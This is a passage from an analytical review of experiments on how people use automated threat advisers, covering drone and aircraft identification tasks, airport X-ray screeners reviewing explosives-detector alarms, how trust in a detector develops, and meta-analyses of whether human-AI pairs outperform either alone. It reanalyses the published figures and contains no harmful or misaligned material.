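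The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. Calculated from the paper's coefficients, the fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. So in the fitted model, more background in AI went with *more* switching for most of the sample, although the raw averages start to fall earlier, at a score of roughly 0.2.

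### Cadets and civilians

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure errors, they looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it.

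The paper reports that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the denominators seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which should have produced about 520 such trials for cadets and 1,560 for civilians. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, so the rates for wrong advice alone are about 8% and 18%. The paper's regression, which uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, gives 8.3% and 18.2%.

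Even those rates understate how often people switch to wrong advice that contradicts their first answer. They include cases where the person had already given the same wrong answer as the machine, and so could not switch to it.

A more serious problem is that the reported figures for rejecting right advice almost certainly include trials in which the advice matched a correct first answer and the person sensibly kept that answer. Kahn and colleagues count 229 trials as rejections of right advice for cadets (44.4%) and 718 for civilians (45.1%), and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But if right advice appeared in about half of the trials, people rejected roughly 90% of it by this count. If every rejection were a refused correction, people's first answers would have been wrong in at least nine in ten of the trials with right advice, yet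 the cadets had got 77% of the practice pictures right.

For that reason, the 44–45% can't be used as a rate of aversion or compared with automation bias. How often cadets refused a real correction depends on how often their first answers were wrong. They refused about half of the real corrections if their first answers were wrong 23% of the time, as in practice, but only about a quarter if they were wrong 15% of the time.

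The same counts suggest a rough balance of gains and losses. Civilians switched to right advice in around 80 trials and to wrong advice in 143, so the adviser made their answers worse overall. For cadets, the figures are around 30 and 20. (The 80 and the 30 are estimates that assume an exactly even split between right and wrong advice, so the cadets' balance in particular could easily be closer to zero.)

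The difference between the groups in following wrong advice looks real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI help, but acknowledge that their design can't establish this. The civilians got only 52% of the practice pictures right, which is about chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend an answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only crudely. The cadets also took the survey three years later, came from one country, and had volunteered in return for a small course bonus. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, whereas civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points.

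Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when a note described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it said the adviser was still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given the information the cadets had, but both kinds of adviser in this experiment gave random advice, so the claim of testing only made cadets more willing to follow random advice.

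### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the gap between the drone and aircraft experiments comes from differences in how the switching rate is calculated. Holbrook and colleagues report switching as a share of contradictions, while the aircraft studies report it as a share of all rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-answer question contradicts people about half the time, however accurate they are, so the aircraft rates need to be doubled before they can be compared with the drone rates.

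| | Switches as a share of all rounds with advice | Switches as a share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Students, drone task | about 30% | 58% |
| Online adults, drone task | about 35% | 67% |
| Nine-country sample, aircraft task | 23% | about 46% |
| Young civilians, aircraft task | 23% | about 46% |
| Cadets, aircraft task | 14% | about 28% |

The last three estimates assume that people rarely abandoned an answer the adviser supported, as they rarely did in the drone experiments. The bottom two rows are uncertain because Kahn and colleagues also report overall switching rates about half as high, 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets. In both sets of figures, cadets switched much less than civilians.

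The rest of the gap may depend a lot on whether people could check the answer. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so a participant who wanted to reconsider had only a memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture contained enough information to settle the question.

In an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets watch video clips through the sight of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, but the cadets could still see the scene. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly.

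The labels appeared alongside the scene and nobody recorded a first judgement, so this was not a true second opinion. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The cadets did not always decide well when they relied on their own eyes. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the approaching person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

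Time pressure explains less of the switching than one might expect. Participants in the drone task had unlimited time to answer after the photographs disappeared, yet they switched more than people in the aircraft task, who had a time limit. In the nine-country survey, switching on AI advice was only about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds than in the easier ones.

Feedback may matter more. In the aircraft task, people learned in practice how good they were, but never how good the adviser was. Participants in the drone task learned neither. People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback if it contradicts something they are sure of. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise probabilities after AI recommendations, looked at cases in which the AI contradicted a belief held with at least 90% certainty and the person barely changed their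 estimate. On the next task, people revised their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The paper calls this only suggestive, because people who rarely revise anything account for many of these cases. In the drone task, average confidence in the first answer was about 55 out of 100, so few participants can have been sure enough to judge the robot this way.

### Better advice would change the verdict

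Both the drone and the aircraft experiments used advice that was no better than a coin toss. This makes it easy to see people following bad advice, but it also makes following look worse than it would with a good machine. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, and let *s*ᵣ and *s*ᵥᵥ be how often people switch under contradiction when they were right and when they were wrong. If the machine's errors are independent of the person's, switching improves accuracy overall when the machine's own accuracy *a* satisfies:

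$$a > \frac{p\,s_r}{p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_w}$$

For the students in the drone task, *p* is 72%, and the two switching rates are about 53% and 72%. At those rates, the machine would have to be right more than about 66% of the time for switching to improve their accuracy. With a machine that was right 90% of the time, the same switching rates would have raised their accuracy from 72% to about 86%, instead of lowering it to 63%.

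We need to know how accurate the machine is before we can call a high switching rate automation bias, because switching can be the right response to an accurate machine but disastrous when the machine is often wrong. The drone experiments show that people can readily follow a useless adviser when they are unsure of their own answer and cannot test it. An operator whose system works well in trials and then fails on a new kind of target could be in much the same position, at least for a while.

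### Aversion compared with what?

Evidence from serving personnel seems to point the other way. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a military AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause extensive harm to civilians and their property. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on a human intelligence officer than when relying on the AI system, but that more detailed information removed the gap. He also reports no evidence of automation bias, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

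This study compares responses to two sources of advice, whereas Holbrook and colleagues compare people's answers with the truth. A person can prefer human advice to a machine's and still follow the machine too often. Participants who approved fewer strikes when the AI recommended them were clearly averse to its advice only if they rejected good targets, and they may instead have been rightly careful. The Israeli participants also had no earlier answer of their own to defend. They were approving or refusing a recommendation, which is closer to reviewing an alarm than to getting a second opinion.

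In the nine-country survey, whether people preferred AI or human advice depended on how the note described the adviser. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI. Cadets switched at nearly the same rate for both, 6.5% for AI and 6.1% for humans. A general preference for or against machines doesn't seem to explain all these results.

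### From participants to operators

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that an effect exists and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often a trained operator would give way to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and that future work should include people with relevant expertise. The cadets are closer to trained operators, but they were mostly about 22, worked alone on a short survey, and identified aircraft from a guide they had just learned. An experienced operator would know the equipment better and might have seen it fail. They would also face superiors, colleagues and consequences that no survey reproduces, which could make them more or less likely to give way.

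The mix of cases also differs. Half of the symbols in the drone task marked enemies, so "enemy" and "civilian" were about equally plausible first answers. When only one case in thousands is a real threat, an operator's first answer will nearly always be "no threat", and nearly every contradiction will be an alarm. The drone participants were more willing to drop an alarm than to raise one. That tendency would matter a great deal when threats are rare, but we can't assume that it would persist after hundreds of false alarms. Airport screeners work in conditions much more like these.

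The second-opinion experiments also leave out the half of automation bias in which people fail to act because a system gives no prompt. In both the drone and aircraft tasks, people could reconsider only when the adviser gave an explicit answer, even if that answer was "civilian" or "friendly". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure these failures, because their rounds without advice ended with the first answer. A guard who stops watching a camera feed because the gun detector hasn't gone off may never form a first judgement. To measure that mistake, researchers have to let the machine miss some threats without any alert and see whether people notice them.

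## What goes wrong when people review a machine's alarms?

Airport screeners who work with an explosives detector look at every bag, so they must judge both the bags it marks and the bags it doesn't. Three experiments led by one Swiss researcher gave professional screeners realistic X-ray images and a simulated detector that raised false alarms and missed some bombs. In one of the experiments, the detector also marked the wrong object in bags that held a gun or a knife. Screeners dismissed true alarms, passed bombs the detector had missed, and found fewer knives when some alarms pointed elsewhere in the bag.

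### From alarm to search

Algorithms that detect explosives analyse a bag's materials more than its shapes. They use properties such as density and effective atomic number (roughly, how heavy a material's atoms are), according to the a&s Adria trade article *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. If part of the bag resembles an explosive, the machine draws a red frame around it on the X-ray image. Multi-view machines show the same bag from different angles, which helps when one object hides another.

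Many airports give the screener 15 seconds to decide. Under on-screen resolution, a second officer does a search only if the screener confirms the alarm, while under automatic referral every alarm leads to a search. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre that also provides screener training, reports that most countries use automatic referral with these detectors. Some keep on-screen resolution to reduce searches.

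The experiments imitate multi-view detectors, which have hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%. Newer machines use computed tomography (CT) to build a three-dimensional image. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) puts CT-based detectors at 80% or more hits and 5% or fewer false alarms. An earlier paper by the group bases its expectation that false alarms will fall below 5% on conversations with airports and manufacturers, so the figure is less certain than a published test result. If one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb, a machine with 80% hits and 5% false alarms would still be right in only about one alarm in 630.

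Software that also looks for guns and knives is now reaching checkpoints. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) lists approved products from SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, with the standard each product met but not its hit or false-alarm rates. According to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), automated weapons detection is getting closer, but developers don't have enough training data and the testing standards need to be clearer.

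### True alarms that screeners dismissed

Researchers measure compliance (acting on a machine's alarms) separately from reliance (assuming there is no threat when it gives no alarm), because a screener can distrust the alarms and still depend on the machine to catch threats. Frequent false alarms should lower compliance, because people learn that an alarm usually means nothing. If the machine rarely misses a threat, people learn that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, which should raise reliance. Checkpoint screeners learn both things at once, since false alarms there are frequent and misses are rare.

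Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) compared three simulated detectors in an experiment with 122 screeners, reported in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. The images contained guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. Screeners learn to recognise a complete bomb's wires, detonator and power source, but a bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

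| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that were true | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical multi-view machine | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Typical machine, switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The first two detectors are almost equally sensitive (d′ of about 1.9) and differ mainly in their threshold. Screeners using the first detector ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, the difficult targets. Screeners did much better with complete bombs, finding 79–88% of them across the three detectors, even though the third detector flagged only 21% of explosives.

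How often screeners accepted alarms followed the share of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value) more closely than the false-alarm rate. The first and third detectors had very different false-alarm rates but the same positive predictive value, and screeners accepted their alarms about equally often.

Either guesswork or perfect review could produce the close match between the last two columns. Screeners who were guessing might accept alarms in proportion to how often alarms were right. A perfect reviewer, who accepted every true alarm and rejected every false one, would also accept exactly 30% of alarms when 30% were true. We therefore need to know which alarms people accepted before we can call a compliance rate good or bad.

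These screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the first detector's false alarms. They also probably became more willing to believe an alarm when alarms were more often right, as the cry-wolf explanation predicts. If they had judged alarms the same way with both of the first two detectors, compliance could have risen from 28% to 48% only if they had accepted practically every true alarm and no false ones. That can't be what happened, because they dismissed some bare explosives.

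### Bombs inside laptops and kettles

In a 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues made the bombs harder to recognise by building them into electronic devices, such as laptops and kettles. They analysed results from 98 screeners in three groups. The first group saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. The other two groups had a detector, and one saw the devices in trays while the other saw them inside packed bags. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained bombs. The detector flagged 12 of those 16 and 34 harmless images. The researchers told screeners the detector's hit and false-alarm rates and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

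| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "threat" when the detector flagged a bomb | 58% | 46% |
| Answered "threat" when the detector flagged something harmless | 13% | 8% |
| Answered "no threat" when the detector missed a bomb | 60% | 82% |
| Answered "no threat" when the detector was rightly silent | 91% | 97% |
| Bombs found overall (calculated from the rows above) | about 54% | about 39% |

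The detector alone found 75% of the bombs, so screeners reviewing its alarms on screen missed many that it had flagged. The detector still helped screeners who saw devices in trays. They found more bombs than the group without a detector, although their false-alarm rate nearly doubled. No group without a detector saw devices inside bags, so the experiment can't show whether the detector helped there too.

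Huegli and colleagues attribute the results to difficulty. In a cluttered image, screeners can't tell which alarms are true, so they ignore more of them, and they can't see what the detector has missed, so they rely more on the absence of an alarm. This is plausible, but both effects may come from a single change, a greater tendency to answer "no threat". Screeners gave that answer more often with devices inside bags on all four kinds of image, although the difference on false alarms was not statistically significant. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, was about 1.3 for both groups on flagged images, and about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags on unflagged images.

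On those rough figures, screeners could tell bombs from harmless items almost as well in bags as in trays, and had mainly become more reluctant to call anything a threat. That would explain both their lower compliance and their higher reliance. Testing screeners on packed bags without a detector would help to show whether the machine contributes to this reluctance, because they might be just as reluctant without it.

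The experiment also gave screeners good reason to doubt the alarms. All 34 false alarms fell on the 48 images of harmless devices, so the detector flagged 71% of the harmless devices and 75% of the bombs. Once a screener had seen a laptop with no gun or knife in it, the red frame added almost no evidence of a bomb. The overall false-alarm rate was only 9% because the detector flagged none of the other 288 harmless images.

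Screeners accepted true alarms four to six times as often as false ones, and they must have told them apart mostly by looking at the image itself. Part of what Huegli and colleagues call a cry-wolf effect may have been a sensible response to uninformative alarms. A detector at a real checkpoint would probably spread its false alarms across more kinds of object, and screeners would then have more reason to pay attention to an alarm on a laptop than they did here.

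### Bombs the detector missed

Failing to act because a machine gave no prompt is called an omission error. When the detector failed to flag a bomb, screeners missed 60% of those in trays and 82% of those inside bags. Huegli and colleagues count these misses as omission errors and attribute them to over-reliance on the detector. Some screeners may have looked less carefully because the detector raised no alarm, but others may have looked carefully and seen only a laptop.

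For trays, the group without a detector provides a rough comparison. It found fewer bombs than the group with one, so it must have missed more than about 46%. If the unflagged bombs were about as hard to see as the others, the lack of an alarm explains at most 14 of the 60 percentage points, and most of the misses would have happened anyway. But there were only four unflagged bombs, so one or two unusually hard ones could change this estimate a lot.

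Screeners can be much better at catching the bombs a detector misses. In the 2025 experiment, the simulated detector again found 75% of bombs, but screeners working with it found 90–93%. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. Huegli and colleagues point out that trained screeners can recognise a bomb's components, which a laptop's own circuits would partly hide. Professional screeners can therefore add a lot or almost nothing to equally good detectors, depending on how the bomb is hidden.

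### An alarm in the wrong place

A miscue can draw the screener's attention away from the real threat, as when an explosives alarm marks a harmless object in a bag that also holds a knife. Huegli and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked mainly at the marked areas, and an earlier baggage experiment in which students missed most of the knives when the detector marked the wrong place.

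The 2025 experiment tested 112 professional screeners using 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. The detector raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all of these fell on harmless bags. For another, all fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group had half of each. The researchers told everyone that such wrong alarms could happen. They analysed results from 99 screeners, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete trials.

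Screeners in the two groups with miscues had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than those whose wrong alarms all fell on harmless bags. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to recognise. Screeners took about as long to answer in all three groups, and they recognised most miscues as wrong alarms. A screener can be right to dismiss the marked object and still let a knife through, and a simple count of overrides would misclassify such cases.

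The 8-point loss probably overstates the effect at an airport. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife images had a miscue. If those images account for the whole loss, each miscue lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points. If a real detector wrongly flagged 7% of bags, whether or not they held a knife, screeners would then miss about one more knife in every hundred. The scoring also counted a knife as found only if the screener clicked on it. At an airport, a screener who accepted the miscue would send the bag for a search, and the second officer might still find the knife.

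There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife images had miscues, yet the loss was similar. If miscues alone caused the loss, the drop would be about 32 points per miscue. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to keep searching, because every wrong alarm meant that the bag held a gun or knife. In the mixed group, as at a checkpoint, a wrong alarm didn't mean that. They also expect miscues to do more harm when real threats are rarer.

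### How trust changes with experience

The airport experiments lasted about an hour or an hour and a half, and screeners rated their trust in the detector only at the end. In 2022, those ratings had almost no correlation with compliance or reliance, so asking screeners whether they trust a detector may be a poor way to predict how they will respond to its alarms.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tracked people's trust in a threat detector from one decision to the next. The 130 participants, mostly in their early twenties, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while drones photographed 100 sites. The detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each site. Participants could follow it without checking, or switch screens and search four photographs for a person while the circle kept drifting. After each site, they learned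 whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

Chung and Yang predicted trust with a formula that weighs a person's good and bad experiences of the detector:

$$\text{predicted trust} = \frac{G}{G + B}, \qquad G = G_0 + u\,S, \qquad B = B_0 + v\,F$$

Here *G* and *B* are the person's accumulated good and bad experiences. *S* and *F* count the detector's successes and failures so far, and *u* and *v* are the weights the person gives to each. The starting values *G*₀ and *B*₀ represent the person's good and bad expectations before the task. As experience accumulates, a single success or failure changes the prediction less.

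The participants fell into three groups. The 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed roughly as the formula predicts. The 25 "disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and the trust of the 14 "oscillators" swung unpredictably. Based on the average fitted weights, one failure counted about 15 times as much as one success for disbelievers, but slightly less than one success for the Bayesian group.

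Disbelievers checked the photographs at 78% of sites, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group, and followed the detector without checking at 18%, compared with 42%. The extra checking didn't significantly improve their detection score, which rewarded speed as well as accuracy, and it lowered their average on the joystick task to 562 points, against 695 for the Bayesian group. A screener with a queue faces a similar trade-off. These figures combine "Danger" and "Clear" results, so they can't show whether disbelievers distrusted "Danger" more.

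Chung and Yang varied the detector's reliability from 62% to 70% by changing only the share of sites with a threat, from 10% to 50%. The detector caught 80% of threats and raised false alarms at 40% of safe sites in every version, while its positive predictive value rose from 18% to 67%. The mix of the three trust types didn't differ significantly between versions, but with about 26 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

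Chung and Yang built a model that predicted a person's type from traits such as neuroticism and expectations of automation. An employer might hope to use such a model to identify disbelievers before hiring them. The model was right 70% of the time, but guessing "Bayesian" for everyone would do about as well overall, because 70% of participants were in that group. The model correctly classified most of the disbelievers and oscillators, but there were very few of them to test it on.

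Trust may also develop differently at a checkpoint, where screeners don't learn the truth after every bag. When a screener agrees with an alarm, the search usually shows that it was false. A screener who dismisses an alarm and clears a real bomb never finds out, so the mistake gives them no reason to trust the detector more. Outside planted tests, screeners therefore get almost no feedback except that alarms were false.

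### Should flagged bags go straight to search?

In all three papers, the researchers recommend taking the decision about explosives alarms away from the screener, either by automatically sending flagged bags to be searched or by telling screeners to send every one. The 2020 paper limits this to detectors whose positive predictive value is below 50%, which includes practically any detector at a real checkpoint.

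A direct comparison by Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, supports them. It tested screeners at two airports and found that automatic referral detected more explosives than on-screen resolution or no detector. Automatic referral also produced slightly more false alarms, at a level the researchers considered acceptable. Experienced screeners found complete bombs well without help, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job got better at finding both.

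Suppose the detector from the 2022 experiment screens a million bags, 100 of them with bombs, and screeners respond to alarms as they did with devices inside bags. On-screen review would miss about 40 of the 75 flagged bombs and avoid about 83,000 searches of harmless bags. Automatic referral would therefore require about 2,000 extra searches for each extra bomb it sent to the second officer. If only ten of the million bags held bombs, it would require about 20,000. That could still be worthwhile to protect an aircraft, but the airport would need space for the bags and staff to search them.

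CASRA calls searching 20% of bags impractical, but cites computer simulations in which an airport could search 5% without extra staff. The case for automatic referral is therefore strong for a CT machine with a 5% false-alarm rate and much weaker for an older machine at 20%. An airport with an older machine could instead raise the detector's threshold. In the 2020 experiment, the stricter detector flagged 60% of explosives with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the typical machine flags 86% of bare explosives and screeners ignore half of those alarms, on-screen review finds at most 57% of bare explosives, and only if screeners catch every one the machine misses. Searching every bag the stricter detector flags would do at least as well on the hardest items, and screeners would find some of the explosives it missed.

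Automatic referral may also create the same cry-wolf problem for the second officer, who would open one harmless bag after another, though a trace test probably depends less on the officer's expectations than a hand search does. Better images could strengthen the case for keeping on-screen review. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026) reports that 3D images substantially improved bomb detection by hold-baggage screeners, who look only at bags a detector has already flagged.

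Under any of these arrangements, Huegli and colleagues want screeners to keep inspecting every image, because detectors miss some bombs that people can see. Manufacturers are moving away from this. Smiths Detection (2026) says the certification of its software for finding prohibited items "clears the way for alarm-only screening", in which operators see only flagged bags and the rest pass unseen.

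People may readily accept seeing only the machine's alarms once the machine seems good enough. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students screen simulated subway baggage, with one mode that hid every image the system judged safe. Students whose system was right 70% of the time found that mode unacceptable, while those with a 90% reliable system rated it above the alternatives. Each group had only six students, and most of the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Even the 90% reliable system would have hidden one in ten threats. Airport screeners and their detector together found 90–93% of bombs in 2025. Alarm-only screening would match that only if the detector reached that rate by itself and the operator accepted every true alarm.

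## Does a person with a machine do better than either alone?

In one of the Swiss experiments, screeners working with a detector found more bombs than the detector did alone, but in another, screeners searching packed bags found fewer. Whether the person helped depends on what we compare the person and machine together with.

### What to compare the pair with

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, and 76 of them reported positive results. Doing better than the person alone is a weak test, because a person can pass it by copying a more accurate machine some of the time. The imaginary reviewer who copied the machine in half of all cases would pass it, but was less accurate than the machine.

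In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people deciding whether to accept or reject a computer's alignment of medical images were more accurate with an AI's help than alone, but less accurate than the AI by itself. Weighted to match the real mix of cases, their accuracy was 54.7% alone and 68.1% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI itself was right in 76% of cases, going by the paper's breakdown of its answers.

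To find out whether a reviewer improves detection, an organisation can compare the results of the reviewer and machine together against those of the machine alone. If the pair does worse, the reviewer may have had nothing useful to add, or may have had useful evidence but combined it badly with the machine's. To tell which, researchers calculate the best result anyone could get from the two sets of judgements.

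### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) made all three comparisons in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. In three experiments with about 40 people each, participants judged whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue. The true mix was 52% to 48%. An automated aid was right 93% of the time. The researchers told participants how accurate the aid was and, after every answer, whether they had been right.

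If orange is counted as the target, participants in the first experiment had a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 14% on their own. With the aid, their hit rate was 90% and their false alarm rate was 10%. They would have done better still by always following the aid's recommendation.

The table compares this result with several strategies. The hit and false-alarm rates are calculated for someone with the average unaided rates from the first experiment. The last column gives the published differences in sensitivity (d′) between each strategy and people's actual performance in the three experiments.

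| Strategy | Hits | False alarms | Strategy's lead over people, in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the aid's confidence and one's own in the best way | 96% | 4% | 0.97 to 1.06 |
| Make the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answer | 95% | 5% | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Answer "orange" if either does | 99% | 20% | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Always follow whichever is better, here the aid | 93% | 7% | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Follow the aid 93% of the time | 93% | 7% | 0.08 to 0.16 |
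| Follow the aid half of the time | 88% | 10% | −0.31 to −0.23 |
| *What people did in the first experiment* | *90%* | *10%* | |

To make the best use of a yes-or-no answer from an aid, a person should change their own threshold after hearing it. If the answer is "orange", the person should also answer "orange" unless they see strong evidence of blue. Participants moved their thresholds in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

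Their sensitivity came closest to that of someone who follows a 93% accurate aid 93% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it resembles guessing "heads" 70% of the time for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, when always guessing "heads" would win more often. The resemblance doesn't prove that participants were doing this, because their thresholds moved much less than the strategy predicts. (The average rates in the table look closer to following the aid half of the time, but when Bartlett and McCarley compared each person's d′ with the prediction for that person, people did better than that.)

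Giving participants the aid's confidence as a number didn't help noticeably, and neither did awarding points for right answers.

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley then moved the test to X-ray images of baggage, in which participants looked for a knife with the help of another 93% accurate aid. People did worse than in the colour task. Their results were closest to what they would get by following the aid half of the time, which has the same effect as settling every disagreement by a coin toss. This held when the researchers changed how common knives were and when the aid gave its answer. A person who is less accurate than the aid and uses it this way cancels half of its advantage.

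Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, where they reanalysed five experiments in which people used face-recognition software to decide whether two photographs showed the same person.

People underuse a 93% accurate aid, yet participants in the drone experiments readily followed a robot that was guessing. Both results could come from people adjusting too little to the adviser's quality. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) supports this explanation. Its 127 participants fell furthest short of the best possible result when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they should have depended on it most. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found that workers gave an AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Their accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points,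 which again shows that people can do better with advice than alone even when they underuse it.

Pride may also limit how much people gain from a machine's help. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker matched the AI's 85% accuracy alone, but some exceeded it with the AI's help. About a quarter fewer workers exceeded it when others could see how much they relied on the AI.

### Which of the two was better to begin with

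*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| | Pair compared with | Average difference (*g*) |
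|---|---|---|
| All experiments | People alone | +0.64 |
| All experiments | The better of the two | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | The better of the two | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with the AI's help, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did worse than that benchmark on tasks that required choosing between set options, as threat detection does, and tended to do better than it on tasks that required creating something. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system.

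The last two rows are more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment in which people did different tasks with an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This would explain why the Swiss screeners added most when the bombs were easy to recognise. It also means that as detectors improve, a person's involvement will probably lower accuracy on more tasks.

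More recent work on visual judgement mostly fits this pattern. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people matching faces with an AI's help did no better overall than the AI alone. Telling them how accurate the AI was gave no advantage. Showing them its similarity rating for the two faces made them rely on it more, but didn't help them notice its mistakes. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With AI help, they usually did no better than the AI at marking individual awakenings. But they often beat it on the total count, which matters clinically, when they used a transparent AI to check work they had already done.

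Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments like these underestimate people. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten gave such feedback. In those, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). In the rest, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), although both estimates are compatible with no difference. The gap was wider among studies in which the AI explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

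This objection is reasonable, but as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also got feedback after every answer over 150 trials with the aid, far more than checkpoint screeners get, and they still did worse than the aid.

### Novices, experts and the clock

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 30 students on images of bags, half of which held a gun or knife. Half of each group could use an aid that flagged every bag with a weapon but sometimes raised false alarms or marked the wrong object. The hit and false-alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

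| | d′ | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.15 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 67% | 15% |
| Screeners alone | 2.29 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 84% | 9% |

The aid made students better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but screeners hardly improved at this. Screeners found more weapons mainly because they called more things weapons, and telling them to be stricter might have had the same effect. Hügli and colleagues likewise found small benefits where screeners were already good and large ones where they weren't.

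Screeners nevertheless agreed with the aid's alarms more often than students did (76% vs. 58%). Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts used the aid to confirm their own decisions. But two accurate observers will often agree without either influencing the other.

Even the certified screeners caught far fewer of the weapons than the machine, which flagged every bag that contained one. Searching every flagged bag would have caught all the weapons, but if the machine's two kinds of failure were equally common, it would also have meant searching about a quarter of the harmless bags.

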